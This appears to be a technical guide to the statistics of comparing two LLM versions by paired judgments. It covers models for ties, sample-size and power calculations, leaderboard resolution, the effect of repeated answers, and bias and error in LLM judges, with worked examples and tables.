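A developer who wants to rank more than two versions usually fits a model that gives each version a strength. In the *Bradley–Terry model*, a version with strength a beats one with strength b with probability a/(a + b). This model doesn't allow for ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Chatbot Arena dealt with this by counting a tie as half a win for each side. It also sets out two older models that give ties their own probability.

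Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes that a judge can't perceive a difference smaller than some threshold. The new version has to be better by more than that threshold to win:

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{a}{a + \nu b}, \qquad P(\text{loss}) = \frac{b}{\nu a + b}$$

The number ν is at least 1 and grows with the threshold. Whatever probability remains goes to ties. Davidson's model, from 1970, adds a term for ties to the Bradley–Terry formula:

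$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{a}{a + b + \nu\sqrt{ab}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{ab}}{a + b + \nu\sqrt{ab}}$$

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that Davidson started from Luce's choice axiom, which requires the probability of a win divided by the probability of a loss to equal a/b. Rao and Kupper's model does not satisfy this axiom.

Fitting these models to the running example shows how large the difference is. The last column gives each ratio of strengths in points on the Elo scale, a chess rating scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

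| Method | Ratio of strengths, new to old | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry with half a win per tie | 520/480 = 1.08 | 14 |
| Rao–Kupper | 1.25 | 39 |
| Davidson | 120/80 = 1.50 | 70 |

Davidson's ratio is wins divided by losses, so for two versions it gives the same result as dropping ties. All three methods give a lead of zero if wins equal losses. They differ only in how large a lead they give for the same results, so the gaps on two leaderboards that treat ties differently are not comparable. *Before the Action*, for instance, uses Davidson's model, so its gaps will be wider than those of a leaderboard that splits ties.

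Both models assume that ties become more likely as two chatbots get closer in strength, but arena data fit this assumption badly. Ameli and colleagues found that with a single number ν for all pairs of chatbots, the models' errors on ties exceeded 10%. Letting ν vary by pair reduced those errors about a hundredfold. Tang and colleagues left ties out when updating the ratings. This improved four rating systems' predictions of later votes by between 0.5% and 3.0% on average, relative to the original accuracy, even though those votes included ties. Dropping the same number of votes at random brought no such gain.

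Ties can also make a set of verdicts inconsistent. A judge may call versions A and B equal, and B and C equal, and still prefer A to C, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. *Pair Difficulty Matters* cites a finding that 85% to 90% of such inconsistencies involve ties. A ranking model fitted to all the verdicts produces a consistent ranking despite them.

When every model answers every question, the choice of ranking method has little effect on the order of the models. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) ran 20 models 80 times on each of four mathematics benchmarks and ranked them by 72 methods, including those of Rao and Kupper and of Davidson. Depending on the benchmark, 19 to 34 of the other methods ranked the models exactly as average accuracy did, and most of the rest came close.

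## How many paired judgments are needed

With 200 decided pairs, the sign test in the running example has about a 79% chance of detecting a true win share of 60%, but only a 26% chance of detecting 55%. A developer can calculate these figures before running any prompts and use them to choose how many prompts to run. The calculation requires a significance level, a power, the smallest difference worth detecting and the decided rate. By convention, the significance level is 5% (two-sided) and the power is 80%, and the figures below use these values unless stated otherwise. The smallest difference worth detecting depends on the product, and the decided rate depends on the versions being compared.

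### Choosing the smallest difference worth detecting

If an assistant answers 100,000 requests a month, a net difference of 1 point means that wins exceed losses by 1,000 requests. If the new version costs more to run, or if customers would have to rewrite their prompts, the developer may think 1,000 too few to justify the switch and 4,000 plenty. The smallest difference worth detecting is then between 1 and 4 points, and the developer has to choose a figure before seeing any results. If switching has no drawbacks, any real gain is worth having, and the budget for prompts limits how small a difference the developer can detect.

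The net difference is usually a better unit for this choice than the win share, because the same win share can mean a large gain or a negligible one, depending on the tie rate.

Forecasting the expected improvement helps a developer judge whether a comparison has a realistic chance of detecting it. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) brought power analysis to the attention of language researchers in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. They used 119 accuracy comparisons from 14 papers on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, to predict the size of the next improvement on each task. Comparisons on the three smallest GLUE test sets had little chance of detecting the predicted improvement. For MRPC, a 1,725-item test of recognising paraphrases, papers that claimed an improvement reported 0.63 points on average, but the test set could reliably detect only differences of about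 1.62 points or more. Card and colleagues suggested enlarging such test sets or retiring them.

### Deriving the number of prompts

Connor published a widely used formula for this problem in 1987. It can be derived by scoring each prompt 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, so the average score is the net difference. The decided rate is d, the true net difference is δ and the number of prompts is N.

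The variance of a score is its average square minus the square of its average. The squared score is 1 for a win or a loss and 0 for a tie, so the average square is d, the share of judgments that aren't ties. The average score is δ, so the variance is d − δ². If the versions are equally good, δ is zero and the variance is d.

The test declares the new version better when the observed net difference is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. With z<sub>α</sub> for the 1.96, the cut-off is

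$$z_\alpha \sqrt{d/N}$$

If the true net difference is δ, the results of repeated comparisons scatter around δ with a standard error of √((d − δ²)/N). A power of 80% means that 80% of those results land above the cut-off. On a normal curve, 80% of results lie above the point 0.842 standard errors below the centre, so the cut-off has to be at that point. With z<sub>β</sub> for the 0.842,

$$z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{d}{N}} = \delta - z_\beta \sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{N}}$$

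Multiplying by √N, collecting the terms and squaring gives Connor's formula:

$$N = \frac{\left(z_\alpha \sqrt{d} + z_\beta \sqrt{d - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

In the running example, d is 0.20 and δ is 0.04, so

$$N = \frac{(1.96 \times 0.4472 + 0.842 \times 0.4454)^2}{0.0016} \approx 979$$

or about 980 prompts. With that many, the cut-off is a net difference of 2.8 points, and a version that is truly 4 points better will exceed it four times out of five.

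The following table gives the number of prompts for other cases, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Decided rate | 1-point net difference | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,920 | 980 | 430 | 240 |
| 10% | 7,850 | 1,960 | 870 | 490 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,920 | 1,740 | 980 |
| 40% | 31,390 | 7,850 | 3,490 | 1,960 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of prompts needed. Raising the power to 90% adds about a third, and tightening the significance level to 1% adds about half. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs about a fifth fewer prompts. These figures assume one answer per prompt from each version, reliable verdicts and unrelated prompts. Real evaluations often need more prompts.

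### Counting decided pairs instead

The same formula gives the number of decided pairs needed for a given win share. If only decided pairs count, d is 1 and δ is 2 × win share − 1.

| True win share | Decided pairs for 80% power | Decided pairs for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 29 | 38 |
| 65% | 85 | 113 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |
| 52% | about 4,900 | about 6,560 |

*Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether language models treat groups fairly, used such figures to plan its refusal test, which originally had 30 pairs of prompts. A power calculation showed that 30 pairs could reveal only flagrant one-sidedness, because if 9 of them (30%) were decided, those 9 would have to split 91% to 9%. The designers raised the number of pairs to 50, but the test can still detect a three-to-one imbalance only if about 30 are decided.

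In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) applied a nearly identical formula to votes from Chatbot Arena. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decided votes each, the median win share of the preferred model was about 82%, and 26 decided votes would be enough to detect a preference that strong with 90% power. But in six of the pairs, the win share was within 10 points of 50%, and a typical pair in that group would need about 500 votes. Two successive versions of one model are probably more like these close pairs than the median pair, so a few dozen judgments may not be enough to compare them.

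These formulas use a normal approximation, and the exact sign test is slightly stricter, so it needs more pairs. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* reports that the exact test has considerably less power than the chi-square version across a range of settings, most with small samples. The loss of power is modest at the sample size of the running example. In *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, Düvel and Kopiez (2022) calculated requirements for a case with 12% wins and 8% losses, the same proportions as in the running example. For a one-sided test, the approximate methods gave between 763 and 790 pairs, and the exact method gave 814. Connor's formula gives 771, so adding about 5% to its result covers the difference. For the two-sided test, this raises the requirement from 980 prompts to about 1,030.

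### Why more ties can mean fewer prompts

The number of prompts needed increases down each column of the table. For a fixed net difference, a comparison with fewer ties needs more prompts, even though ties contribute nothing to the test.

On 1,000 prompts, a 4-point net difference is always a lead of 40, but that lead can come from 70 wins and 30 losses (z = 4.0), 120 and 80 (z = 2.83), or 220 and 180 (z = 2.0). The extra decided pairs are split equally between wins and losses, so they add noise without adding to the lead.

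If the win share stays the same, however, more ties mean that more prompts are needed. A version with a win share of 60% needs about 194 decided pairs whatever the tie rate. Collecting them takes about 980 prompts when 20% of pairs are decided, 1,960 at 10% and 3,920 at 5%. The net difference at those three rates is 4 points, 2 points and 1 point.

Results from a public leaderboard show how much the decided rate matters. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) calculated how many questions are needed to separate neighbouring models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subject categories.

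| Models compared | Gap in accuracy | Decided rate | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| calme-3.2-78b and calme-3.1-78b | 1.18 points | 3% | 1,697 |
| Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz | 1.88 points | 26% | 5,787 |

The smaller gap needs fewer than a third as many questions, because the two calme models seldom disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about long videos, draws the same conclusion. On the same number of questions, a 3.0-point gain from adding evidence to the prompt was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from choosing different video frames, because adding evidence changed far fewer verdicts.

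Which of the two rules applies depends on why the tie rate changes. If a judge starts calling ties on pairs it used to settle more or less at random, the lead stays about the same and the noise falls, so the developer needs fewer prompts. If the developer instead adds easy prompts that both versions answer well, the lead is diluted and the comparison needs more prompts.

### Estimating the decided rate with a pilot

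*Sample Size Calculator*, from the Indian veterinary epidemiology institute NIVEDI, describes the decided rate as the input people most often guess badly. The two versions' accuracies don't determine it. If one version scores 62% and the other 58%, the decided rate could be as low as 4%, if the better version wins every decided pair, or as high as 80%, if the versions mostly succeed on different questions. Connor's formula gives about 190 questions for a decided rate of 4% and 3,920 for 80%.

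The simplest remedy is a small pilot run on prompts of the same kind. If 40 of 200 pilot prompts give a decided pair, the estimated share of decided pairs is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 26%. To detect a 4-point net difference, the developer would need about 730 prompts if the true share is 15% and 1,270 if it is 26%, so it is safer to plan for the larger number.

NIVEDI gives the opposite advice, that it is safer to guess too low. That is correct for its calculator, which takes the ratio of wins to losses as an input and so holds the win share fixed. A developer who instead fixes the net difference and follows that advice will have too few prompts.

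Earlier comparisons can take the place of a pilot. Card and colleagues measured how often pairs of models agreed on the validation questions and on the hidden test questions of SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Across all submitted models, the two rates had a correlation of 0.99. Agreement on older questions is therefore a good guide, provided the new questions come from the same source. For the GLUE benchmark, Card and colleagues could also predict agreement closely from the older model's accuracy and the size of the improvement.

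A pilot is much less useful for estimating how much better the new version is. Lee suggests collecting 30 to 100 decided judgments and calculating the full requirement from their win share. In Lee's example, 28 wins out of 50 give a win share of 56% and a requirement of 731 decided judgments for 90% power. But the 95% interval for that win share runs from about 42% to 70%. If the true win share is 70%, about 66 judgments would be enough, and if it is 50%, there is no difference to detect. Such a pilot can serve as a rough screen, as Lee intends, but the target number of judgments should be based on the smallest difference worth detecting.

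A developer can keep the pilot prompts in the final comparison if they looked only at how many pairs were decided, because the number of ties doesn't predict which version will come out ahead when the two are equally good. Checking the wins and losses and then deciding whether to continue requires a sequential design, because it creates a second opportunity to get a significant result by chance.

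If the developer's target is a win share, they don't need to know the decided rate. They can run prompts until they have, for example, 783 decided pairs, and only then count the wins.

### Paired and unpaired planning

Miller gives a sample-size formula that also covers finer scores than right and wrong:

$$N = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2 \times \text{variance of the paired difference}}{\delta^2}$$

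Miller's example uses a variance of 1/9 and a target difference of 3 points. This requires 969 questions, so Miller advises that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. On a right-or-wrong benchmark, a variance of 1/9 corresponds to a decided rate of about 11%, and Connor's formula gives nearly the same number of questions. At a decided rate of 20%, a 3-point difference needs about 1,740 questions. A thousand questions is therefore a reasonable minimum for versions that seldom disagree, but too few for many other comparisons.

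The variance in that formula already accounts for pairing. In the running example, a planner who ignored the pairing would use a variance of about 0.48 instead of 0.20 and conclude that each version must answer about 2,350 questions, rather than 980, for the same power.

Kotawala measured this saving on real models. The data came from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. Five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had each answered the same questions in four benchmarks, which gave 40 comparisons. The paired requirement was smaller than the unpaired one in every case, by a median factor of 2.15. The middle half of the factors lay between 1.60 and 2.75, and the largest was 5.39. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's own sample-size formula assumes a paired analysis.)

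How much pairing reduces the number of prompts needed depends on the correlation between the two models' results, which is 0 if their successes are unrelated and close to 1 if they nearly always succeed and fail together. The unpaired requirement is about 1/(1 − correlation) times the paired one. In the running example the correlation is 0.59, which gives the factor of 2.4. An unpaired plan is therefore safe but wasteful, because it leads the developer to collect more prompts than they need or to give up on a feasible comparison.

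### A calculator shortcut that halves the requirement

A different mistake leaves the developer with too few prompts. Many power calculators handle only independent groups, so a user may multiply the calculator's answer by (1 − correlation) to allow for pairing. Kotawala tried this for accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30. Three of the sources tested gave 736 prompts: a formula in Cohen's 1988 textbook on power, the free program G\*Power and the R package pwr. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 515, but the correct paired requirement is 1,028.

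The shortcut gives too few questions because 736 accounts for the variance of only one model's score. When two models have similar accuracies, the variance of their difference is about 2 × (1 − correlation) times the variance of a single score, and the shortcut leaves out the 2. Kotawala proves that for small differences the shortcut always gives close to half the number of questions needed. With 515 questions, the test would detect the 5-point difference only about 51% of the time.

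Other calculators return a figure that already covers both models. For the same accuracies, the Python library statsmodels gives 1,471, and multiplying by 0.7 gives the correct figure of about 1,030. Kotawala doesn't claim to know how often published evaluations contain the mistake. A developer can check any calculator by entering 65% and 60%. Multiplying the answer by 0.7 is safe if it is near 1,470, but not if it is near 736.

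Using a calculator made for McNemar's test is simpler. G\*Power's calculator, which Düvel and Kopiez explain, takes the decided rate and the ratio of wins to losses. Stata's *power pairedproportions* command takes the shares of wins and losses, and can also calculate the power or the detectable difference for a given number of prompts. The company Zarathu publishes Connor's formula as a few lines of R code.

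SAS's *The POWER Procedure* describes an exact method that calculates the power of the exact test for every possible number of decided pairs, then averages the results, weighting each by how likely that number is. Planners can use a formula instead. The manual notes that Connor's formula tends to overestimate the number of pairs slightly, while an older one by Miettinen is a little more accurate but can underestimate it. *Power and sample size evaluation for the mcnemar test* explains that such formulas differ mainly in the variance they assume when a difference exists.

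Simulation can estimate power even where no formula exists. Card and colleagues recommend generating thousands of artificial datasets with the assumed difference and decided rate, running the planned test on each, and counting how often it finds a significant difference in the right direction. *How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) provides sk-power, an open-source Python library for simulating evaluations and estimating the smallest difference they can detect.

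### What public leaderboards can resolve

When the number of questions is already fixed, the same calculation gives the smallest difference that a benchmark can reliably detect:

$$\delta \approx 2.80 \times \sqrt{d/N}$$

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. With 1,000 prompts, the smallest detectable net difference is about 4 points when 20% of the comparisons are decided and about 2 points when 5% are.

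Kotawala used this idea to ask whether leaderboards have enough questions to support their rankings. A gap counts as *resolved* if the benchmark has enough questions for a test to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. Of the 40 comparisons from the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 were unresolved.

| Gap in accuracy | Comparisons | Unresolved | Questions needed, relative to benchmark size (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
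| Up to 1 point | 3 | 3 | 94 times |
| 1 to 2 points | 4 | 4 | 4.2 times |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 | 0.75 times |
| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 | 0.15 times |
| More than 15 points | 6 | 0 | 0.03 times |

Every gap of up to 2 points was unresolved, and every gap above 5 points was resolved. These limits apply only to those four benchmarks and the models compared on them. On MMLU-Pro, which is larger than any of the four, a gap of 0.91 points between two models was resolved because they disagreed on only 5% of questions. Among the ten highest-scoring models there, four of the nine gaps between models adjacent in rank were unresolved, and all four were smaller than 1 point.

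A difference can be statistically significant and still count as "unresolved". The models in eighth and ninth place differed by 0.86 points, with 787 questions favouring one and 684 favouring the other. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.007, which is significant at the 5% level. But detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take 13,086 questions, and the benchmark has 12,032. A result is significant if it is 1.96 standard errors from zero but resolved only if it is 2.80 away, so for a single comparison, "resolved" amounts to requiring a p-value below about 0.005. The running example, with z = 2.83, only just qualifies.

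Kotawala also checked that the formula gives the intended power. For three pairs of models with gaps between 6.3 and 10.1 points, Kotawala drew the calculated number of questions at random from the real data 1,000 times. McNemar's test found a significant difference in 80% to 83% of these draws. With a fifth fewer questions, the rate fell to between 69% and 72%.

### Why not to calculate power from the observed difference

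After a test finds no significant difference, Card et al. and Kotawala both warn against putting the observed difference into a power formula to judge whether the test had a fair chance of detecting a real one.

Observed power is only the p-value in another form. A result exactly on the 5% borderline always has an observed power of about 50%, and a non-significant result always has less. The earlier comparison, with 95 wins and 105 losses, has an observed power of about 11%. Every comparison with the same p-value would give the same figure, including one with a million prompts, so it doesn't show that the comparison was too small.

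The useful figure is the power to detect the difference fixed in advance. With 200 decided pairs, this comparison had about a 79% chance of detecting a 4-point improvement, so not finding one is evidence against an improvement that large. The confidence interval gives the same information more directly.

Kotawala's resolution figures also start from observed gaps, but their purpose is to estimate how large a benchmark would have to be to detect gaps of that size. These estimates are uncertain because the observed gaps are. In the running example, a true difference at the lower end of the interval (1.2 points) would need about 10,000 prompts, and one at the upper end (6.8 points) about 340. When Kotawala resampled the questions for the seven closest pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, four pairs remained clearly unresolved, while the other three could have been either resolved or unresolved.

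Planning a new comparison around a significant difference from a small one is also risky, because significant results from underpowered tests tend to exaggerate the true difference, as Card and colleagues explain. Suppose the new version's true win share is 55%, which is a net difference of 2 points when 20% of pairs are decided. With 200 decided pairs, it needs at least 115 wins, a win share of 57.5%, for a significant result, so every significant win overstates the improvement. These significant wins have an average win share of about 59%, or a net difference of nearly 4 points. A developer who planned the next comparison around that average would use about a quarter of the prompts needed.

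### Removing prompts that never change

A tied prompt takes as much compute to run as a decided one, but on a right-or-wrong benchmark it has no effect on the statistical test. Kübler and colleagues show that deleting every tie would leave the power unchanged, because the number of prompts would shrink while the net difference and the decided rate would grow in proportion, and these effects cancel. They therefore recommend removing questions whose outcomes are unlikely to change when testing for damage from compressing a model.

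The difficulty is knowing in advance which questions will tie. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness in its answers, and marked the questions that it always got right or always got wrong. They then compared the original model with two compressed variants, on the full benchmark and on the remaining 6,807 questions. (They also state that they removed 5,604, which would leave 6,428.)

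| Variant | Decided pairs, all 12,032 questions | Decided pairs, 6,807 questions | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 2,472 | 2,116 | 86% |
| Intermediate results stored in 8 bits | 1,864 | 1,662 | 89% |

Cutting the benchmark by 43% therefore removed only 11% to 14% of the decided pairs, which lowers z by about 6% to 7% if the win share stays the same. A random cut of the same size would have removed about 43% of the decided pairs.

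The screening takes ten runs over the full benchmark, which produce about 120,000 answers. The shorter benchmark then saves about 5,200 answers each time the developer tests a new variant. If the developer reuses the original model's answers, screening reduces the total number of answers only after about 23 variants. It suits a team that tests compressed models every week or already has repeated runs on file.

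Trimming also changes what the net difference means. If the developer removes 400 of the 800 ties in the running example, the test still gives z = 2.83, but the lead of 40 is now out of 600 prompts, so the net difference appears to rise from 4 points to 6.7. The new figure applies only to prompts on which the old version is unreliable. Dividing the lead by the original 1,000 prompts gives the correct 4 points only if all the removed prompts would have been ties. In the MMLU-Pro experiment, 356 of the removed questions were decided pairs for the 4-bit variant. A developer who needs the net difference for all prompts should therefore run the full set, or at least a random sample of the removed prompts.

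The method also assumes that the new version resembles the old one. A compressed model mostly changes its answers on questions that the original already answered inconsistently. A retrained model may learn to solve questions that the old one always failed, and removing those questions would hide its main improvement. It may also start failing questions that the old one always answered correctly, which matters most when the failures are rare and harmful.

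The old version should answer the questions again for the comparison, even when the set is suitable. Some questions stay in the set only because the old version happened to answer them badly, and reusing those answers would make that version look worse than it is.

Lee's results on human preferences suggest a limit to how much selection can help. Lee proves that if the preference for one model is spread evenly over all types of prompt, no allocation of judgments among the types does substantially better than sampling the types in their natural proportions. Concentrating judgments on some types helps only if the difference between the models is concentrated there too. Kübler and colleagues' saving is compatible with this because it comes from removing likely ties, which Lee's analysis leaves out.

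Lee also argues, on weak evidence, that curated prompts make differences easier to detect. Lee cites larger preference margins on MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions, than on Chatbot Arena, but in Lee's table the median win share is about 79% on MT-Bench and 82% on Chatbot Arena, and the closest comparisons are closer on MT-Bench. The MT-Bench data cover only 15 pairs of models, too few to settle the question, so a developer would do better to measure the decided rate and win share on their own prompts.

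## How noisy answers, noisy judges and related prompts raise the number

The requirement of about 980 prompts in the running example already accounts for answers that vary from run to run, because that variation adds decided pairs. Running each prompt several times reduces that variation and lowers the requirement. The figure does not account for a judge who picks the wrong winner or for prompts that resemble one another, both of which raise the requirement.

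### Prompt noise and answer noise

Kübler and colleagues found decided pairs even when they compared a model with itself, so some of the 200 decided pairs in the running example probably arose by chance in a single run. Averaging each version's scores over many runs would show its expected score on each prompt. *Prompt noise* is the variation in the gap between the two versions' expected scores from prompt to prompt, which means a different thousand prompts would give a different average gap. *Answer noise* is the variation in individual answers' scores around the expected scores.

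Miller gives the variance of the average difference over N prompts, with K<sub>A</sub> answers per prompt from one version and K<sub>B</sub> from the other, as

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}\right)$$

Here ω² is the variance across prompts of the expected difference, and each σ² is the average variance of one version's answers to the same prompt. Adding prompts shrinks the whole expression, but adding answers per prompt shrinks only the last two terms.

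Two answers per prompt from each version are enough to estimate these quantities. On a right-or-wrong benchmark, σ² is half the share of prompts on which a version gets one answer right and the other wrong. Suppose that share is 15% for each version in the running example. The two σ² terms then add up to 0.15, which leaves about 0.05 of the total variance of 0.20 for prompt noise. To detect a net difference of 4 points with 80% power, the developer would need:

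| Answers per prompt from each version | Variance per prompt | Prompts needed | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 980 | 1,960 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 610 | 2,450 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 390 | 3,920 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 320 | 6,380 |
| Unlimited | 0.050 | 250 | – |

The first few extra answers per question help most. In Miller's example, which has 198 questions and different variances, going from one answer to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6.

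The average of K answers still contains some answer noise, so to estimate ω², the analyst has to subtract that noise from the variance of the per-prompt averages. Wang tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with five answers per question. Without the correction, the estimate of prompt noise was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

### How much of the noise comes from the answers

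Wang measured answer noise and prompt noise for many pairs of models and found that answer noise is usually larger in paired comparisons. On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from the answers. This makes averaging and pairing far more effective together than separately. On HumanEval's 164 problems, either method alone lowers the difference needed for p = 0.05 from 11 points to about 8, while using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

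Wang's other main example uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model). The paired analysis gave z = 1.7 with one answer per question. Averaging each run's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised z to 3.5. Averaging five independent answers can raise z by a factor of at most √5, or about 2.2, so nearly all the noise came from the answers. Because the checkpoints are slightly different models, the higher z is good evidence that one training run was better than the other, but weaker evidence about whichever single checkpoint a developer would ship.

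Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found a much smaller benefit from repetition. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval for a model's score by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. About 80% of the time, a model either passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five, so there was little answer noise to average away.

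Both results can be right, because Zhou and colleagues looked at single scores and Wang looked at differences between scores. A single score varies mainly because some problems are harder than others, and pairing cancels much of that variation. For the median model in the LeetCode data, answer noise had 0.34 times the variance of prompt noise. If two such models each had a prompt variance of 1, and their expected scores had a correlation of 0.9, the difference between their scores would have a prompt variance of 0.2 and an answer variance of 0.68. More than three quarters of the variance in the difference would then come from the answers.

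*Temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, affects the balance between prompt noise and answer noise. Zhou and colleagues set it low. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that prompt noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and answer noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature is therefore a poor way to reduce noise. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, which removes the answer noise but triples the prompt noise from 1/12 to 1/4. The developer would also be testing a setting that customers may not use.

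Wang's data come only from benchmarks whose questions have correct answers. For open-ended work, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that differences between repeated answers from the same model to the same prompt accounted for about 11% to 34% of total variance. The task was to think of new uses for plastic bottles, so the figures may not carry over to other writing tasks.

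### When to buy more answers and when to buy more prompts

If new prompts cost nothing, one answer per prompt is always the best use of a budget, as the last column of the table shows. Prompts with reliable answer keys are often expensive, however. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of answers for a single score, and the same reasoning works for a difference. Let c<sub>p</sub> be the cost of a new prompt and c<sub>a</sub> the cost of one more answer from each version, including grading. Minimising the variance for a fixed budget gives

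$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{\omega^2} \times \frac{c_p}{c_a}}$$

With the variances assumed above, the first fraction is 3. If a new prompt costs ten times as much as another pair of answers, the best K is between 5 and 6. If they cost the same, it is about 2. Zhou and colleagues also found that precision changes little near the best K, so a rough estimate from a pilot with two or three answers per prompt is good enough. When a benchmark is fixed at 164 questions, the only way to add data is to collect more answers per question.

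Averaged scores are no longer wins, losses and ties, so the sign test does not apply directly. The developer can instead calculate the average difference on each prompt, then divide the mean of these differences by its standard error, as Miller recommends.

Averaging also makes very small differences detectable, though they may not matter in use. In one of Wang's examples, model A is right 60% of the time on every question and model B 90%. A user who sees one answer will notice the difference, but a system that takes the majority of many answers would nearly always be right with either model.

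### A judge who makes random mistakes

Suppose the true win share is p and the judge reverses a fraction e of the decided verdicts at random, whichever version deserved to win. The new version keeps 1 − e of its deserved wins and gains a fraction e of its deserved losses, so the recorded win share is

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The distance from 50% shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. The number of decided pairs needed is roughly proportional to one over the square of that distance, so it grows by about 1/(1 − 2e)². For a true win share of 60%:

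| Verdicts reversed | Recorded win share | Increase, by the formula | Decided pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | – | 194 |
| 5% | 59% | 1.23 times | 240 |
| 10% | 58% | 1.56 times | 304 |
| 20% | 56% | 2.78 times | 543 |
| 30% | 54% | 6.25 times | 1,224 |

At a decided rate of 20%, a judge who randomly reverses one verdict in ten raises the number of prompts needed from 980 to about 1,530. The false-alarm rate stays at 5%, because random reversals don't change a true win share of 50%. Adding prompts therefore fully compensates for this kind of error.

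The increase applies when the developer has set the target as a difference in true quality. If the target is a win share from a pilot with the same judge, the judge's errors have already shrunk it, and correcting for them again would count them twice. To estimate e, the developer can ask careful human raters to judge a random sample of the decided pairs and count how often they reverse the judge's verdict.

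### Bias that more data cannot remove

Suppose the judge picks the longer answer regardless of quality on 10% of decided pairs, and the new version always writes the longer answer. If the two versions were equally good, the new one's win share would be 0.9 × 50% + 10% = 55%. The sign test would then give a significant result about 26% of the time with 200 decided pairs, about 80% of the time with 783, and nearly always with 2,000. Judging each pair in both orders does not remove this bias, because the judge favors the longer answer in either position.

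Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gives a formula that covers random error and bias together, for judges that grade each answer separately. Let J be the share of the old version's correct answers that the judge accepts, minus the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepts. Then

$$\text{judged difference} = J \times \text{true difference} + \text{bias}$$

If the judge is wrong at the same rate e on correct and wrong answers, J equals 1 − 2e, the factor derived above. The bias term is zero if the judge treats both versions alike. Suppose each version solves 60% of the tasks and the judge accepts 90% of the correct solutions from either. If it accepts 50% of the old version's failures but 60% of the new version's, the new version appears better by 0.10 × 40% = 4 points, as large as the net difference in the running example.

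Li found such judges by asking three models whether code changes by 35 AI agents had fixed 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified, then comparing their verdicts with the results of the projects' tests. GPT-6 Sol accepted 2% of one agent's failed changes but 69% of another's. On the same issues, all three judges accepted failed changes from capable agents more often than those from weak ones. Newer versions are usually more capable, so this bias tends to favour them.

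Li then used the judges to compare 20 pairs of versions, which gave 60 comparisons. In eight, the judge's verdicts showed a significant improvement that the tests did not show. In three, the verdicts missed an improvement that the tests had detected. For one upgrade from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tests showed a change of −0.4 points (95% interval −5.2 to +4.4), but the verdicts of GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol showed significant gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points. It is somewhat reassuring that no judge turned a significant improvement into a significant decline. However, in a separate experiment with customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point gap because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's own scoring ignores.

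Correcting the new version's score with the judge's error rates, measured on the old version's answers, raised the average error in Li's coding comparisons from 3.8 points to 19.5. The correction divides by J, which undoes the shrinkage but also enlarges the bias. In the example above, J is 0.4, so a bias of 4 points becomes 10.

A sounder remedy is to have people, or tests, check a random sample of prompts for both current versions. The developer takes the judge's average difference between the versions over all prompts, then adds the average amount by which the checked differences exceed the judge's on the sample. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) works through a case with four equally good conditions and 30 human ratings for each. The judge's bias produced a false finding every time without the correction,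 and the rate fell to 3.7% with it.

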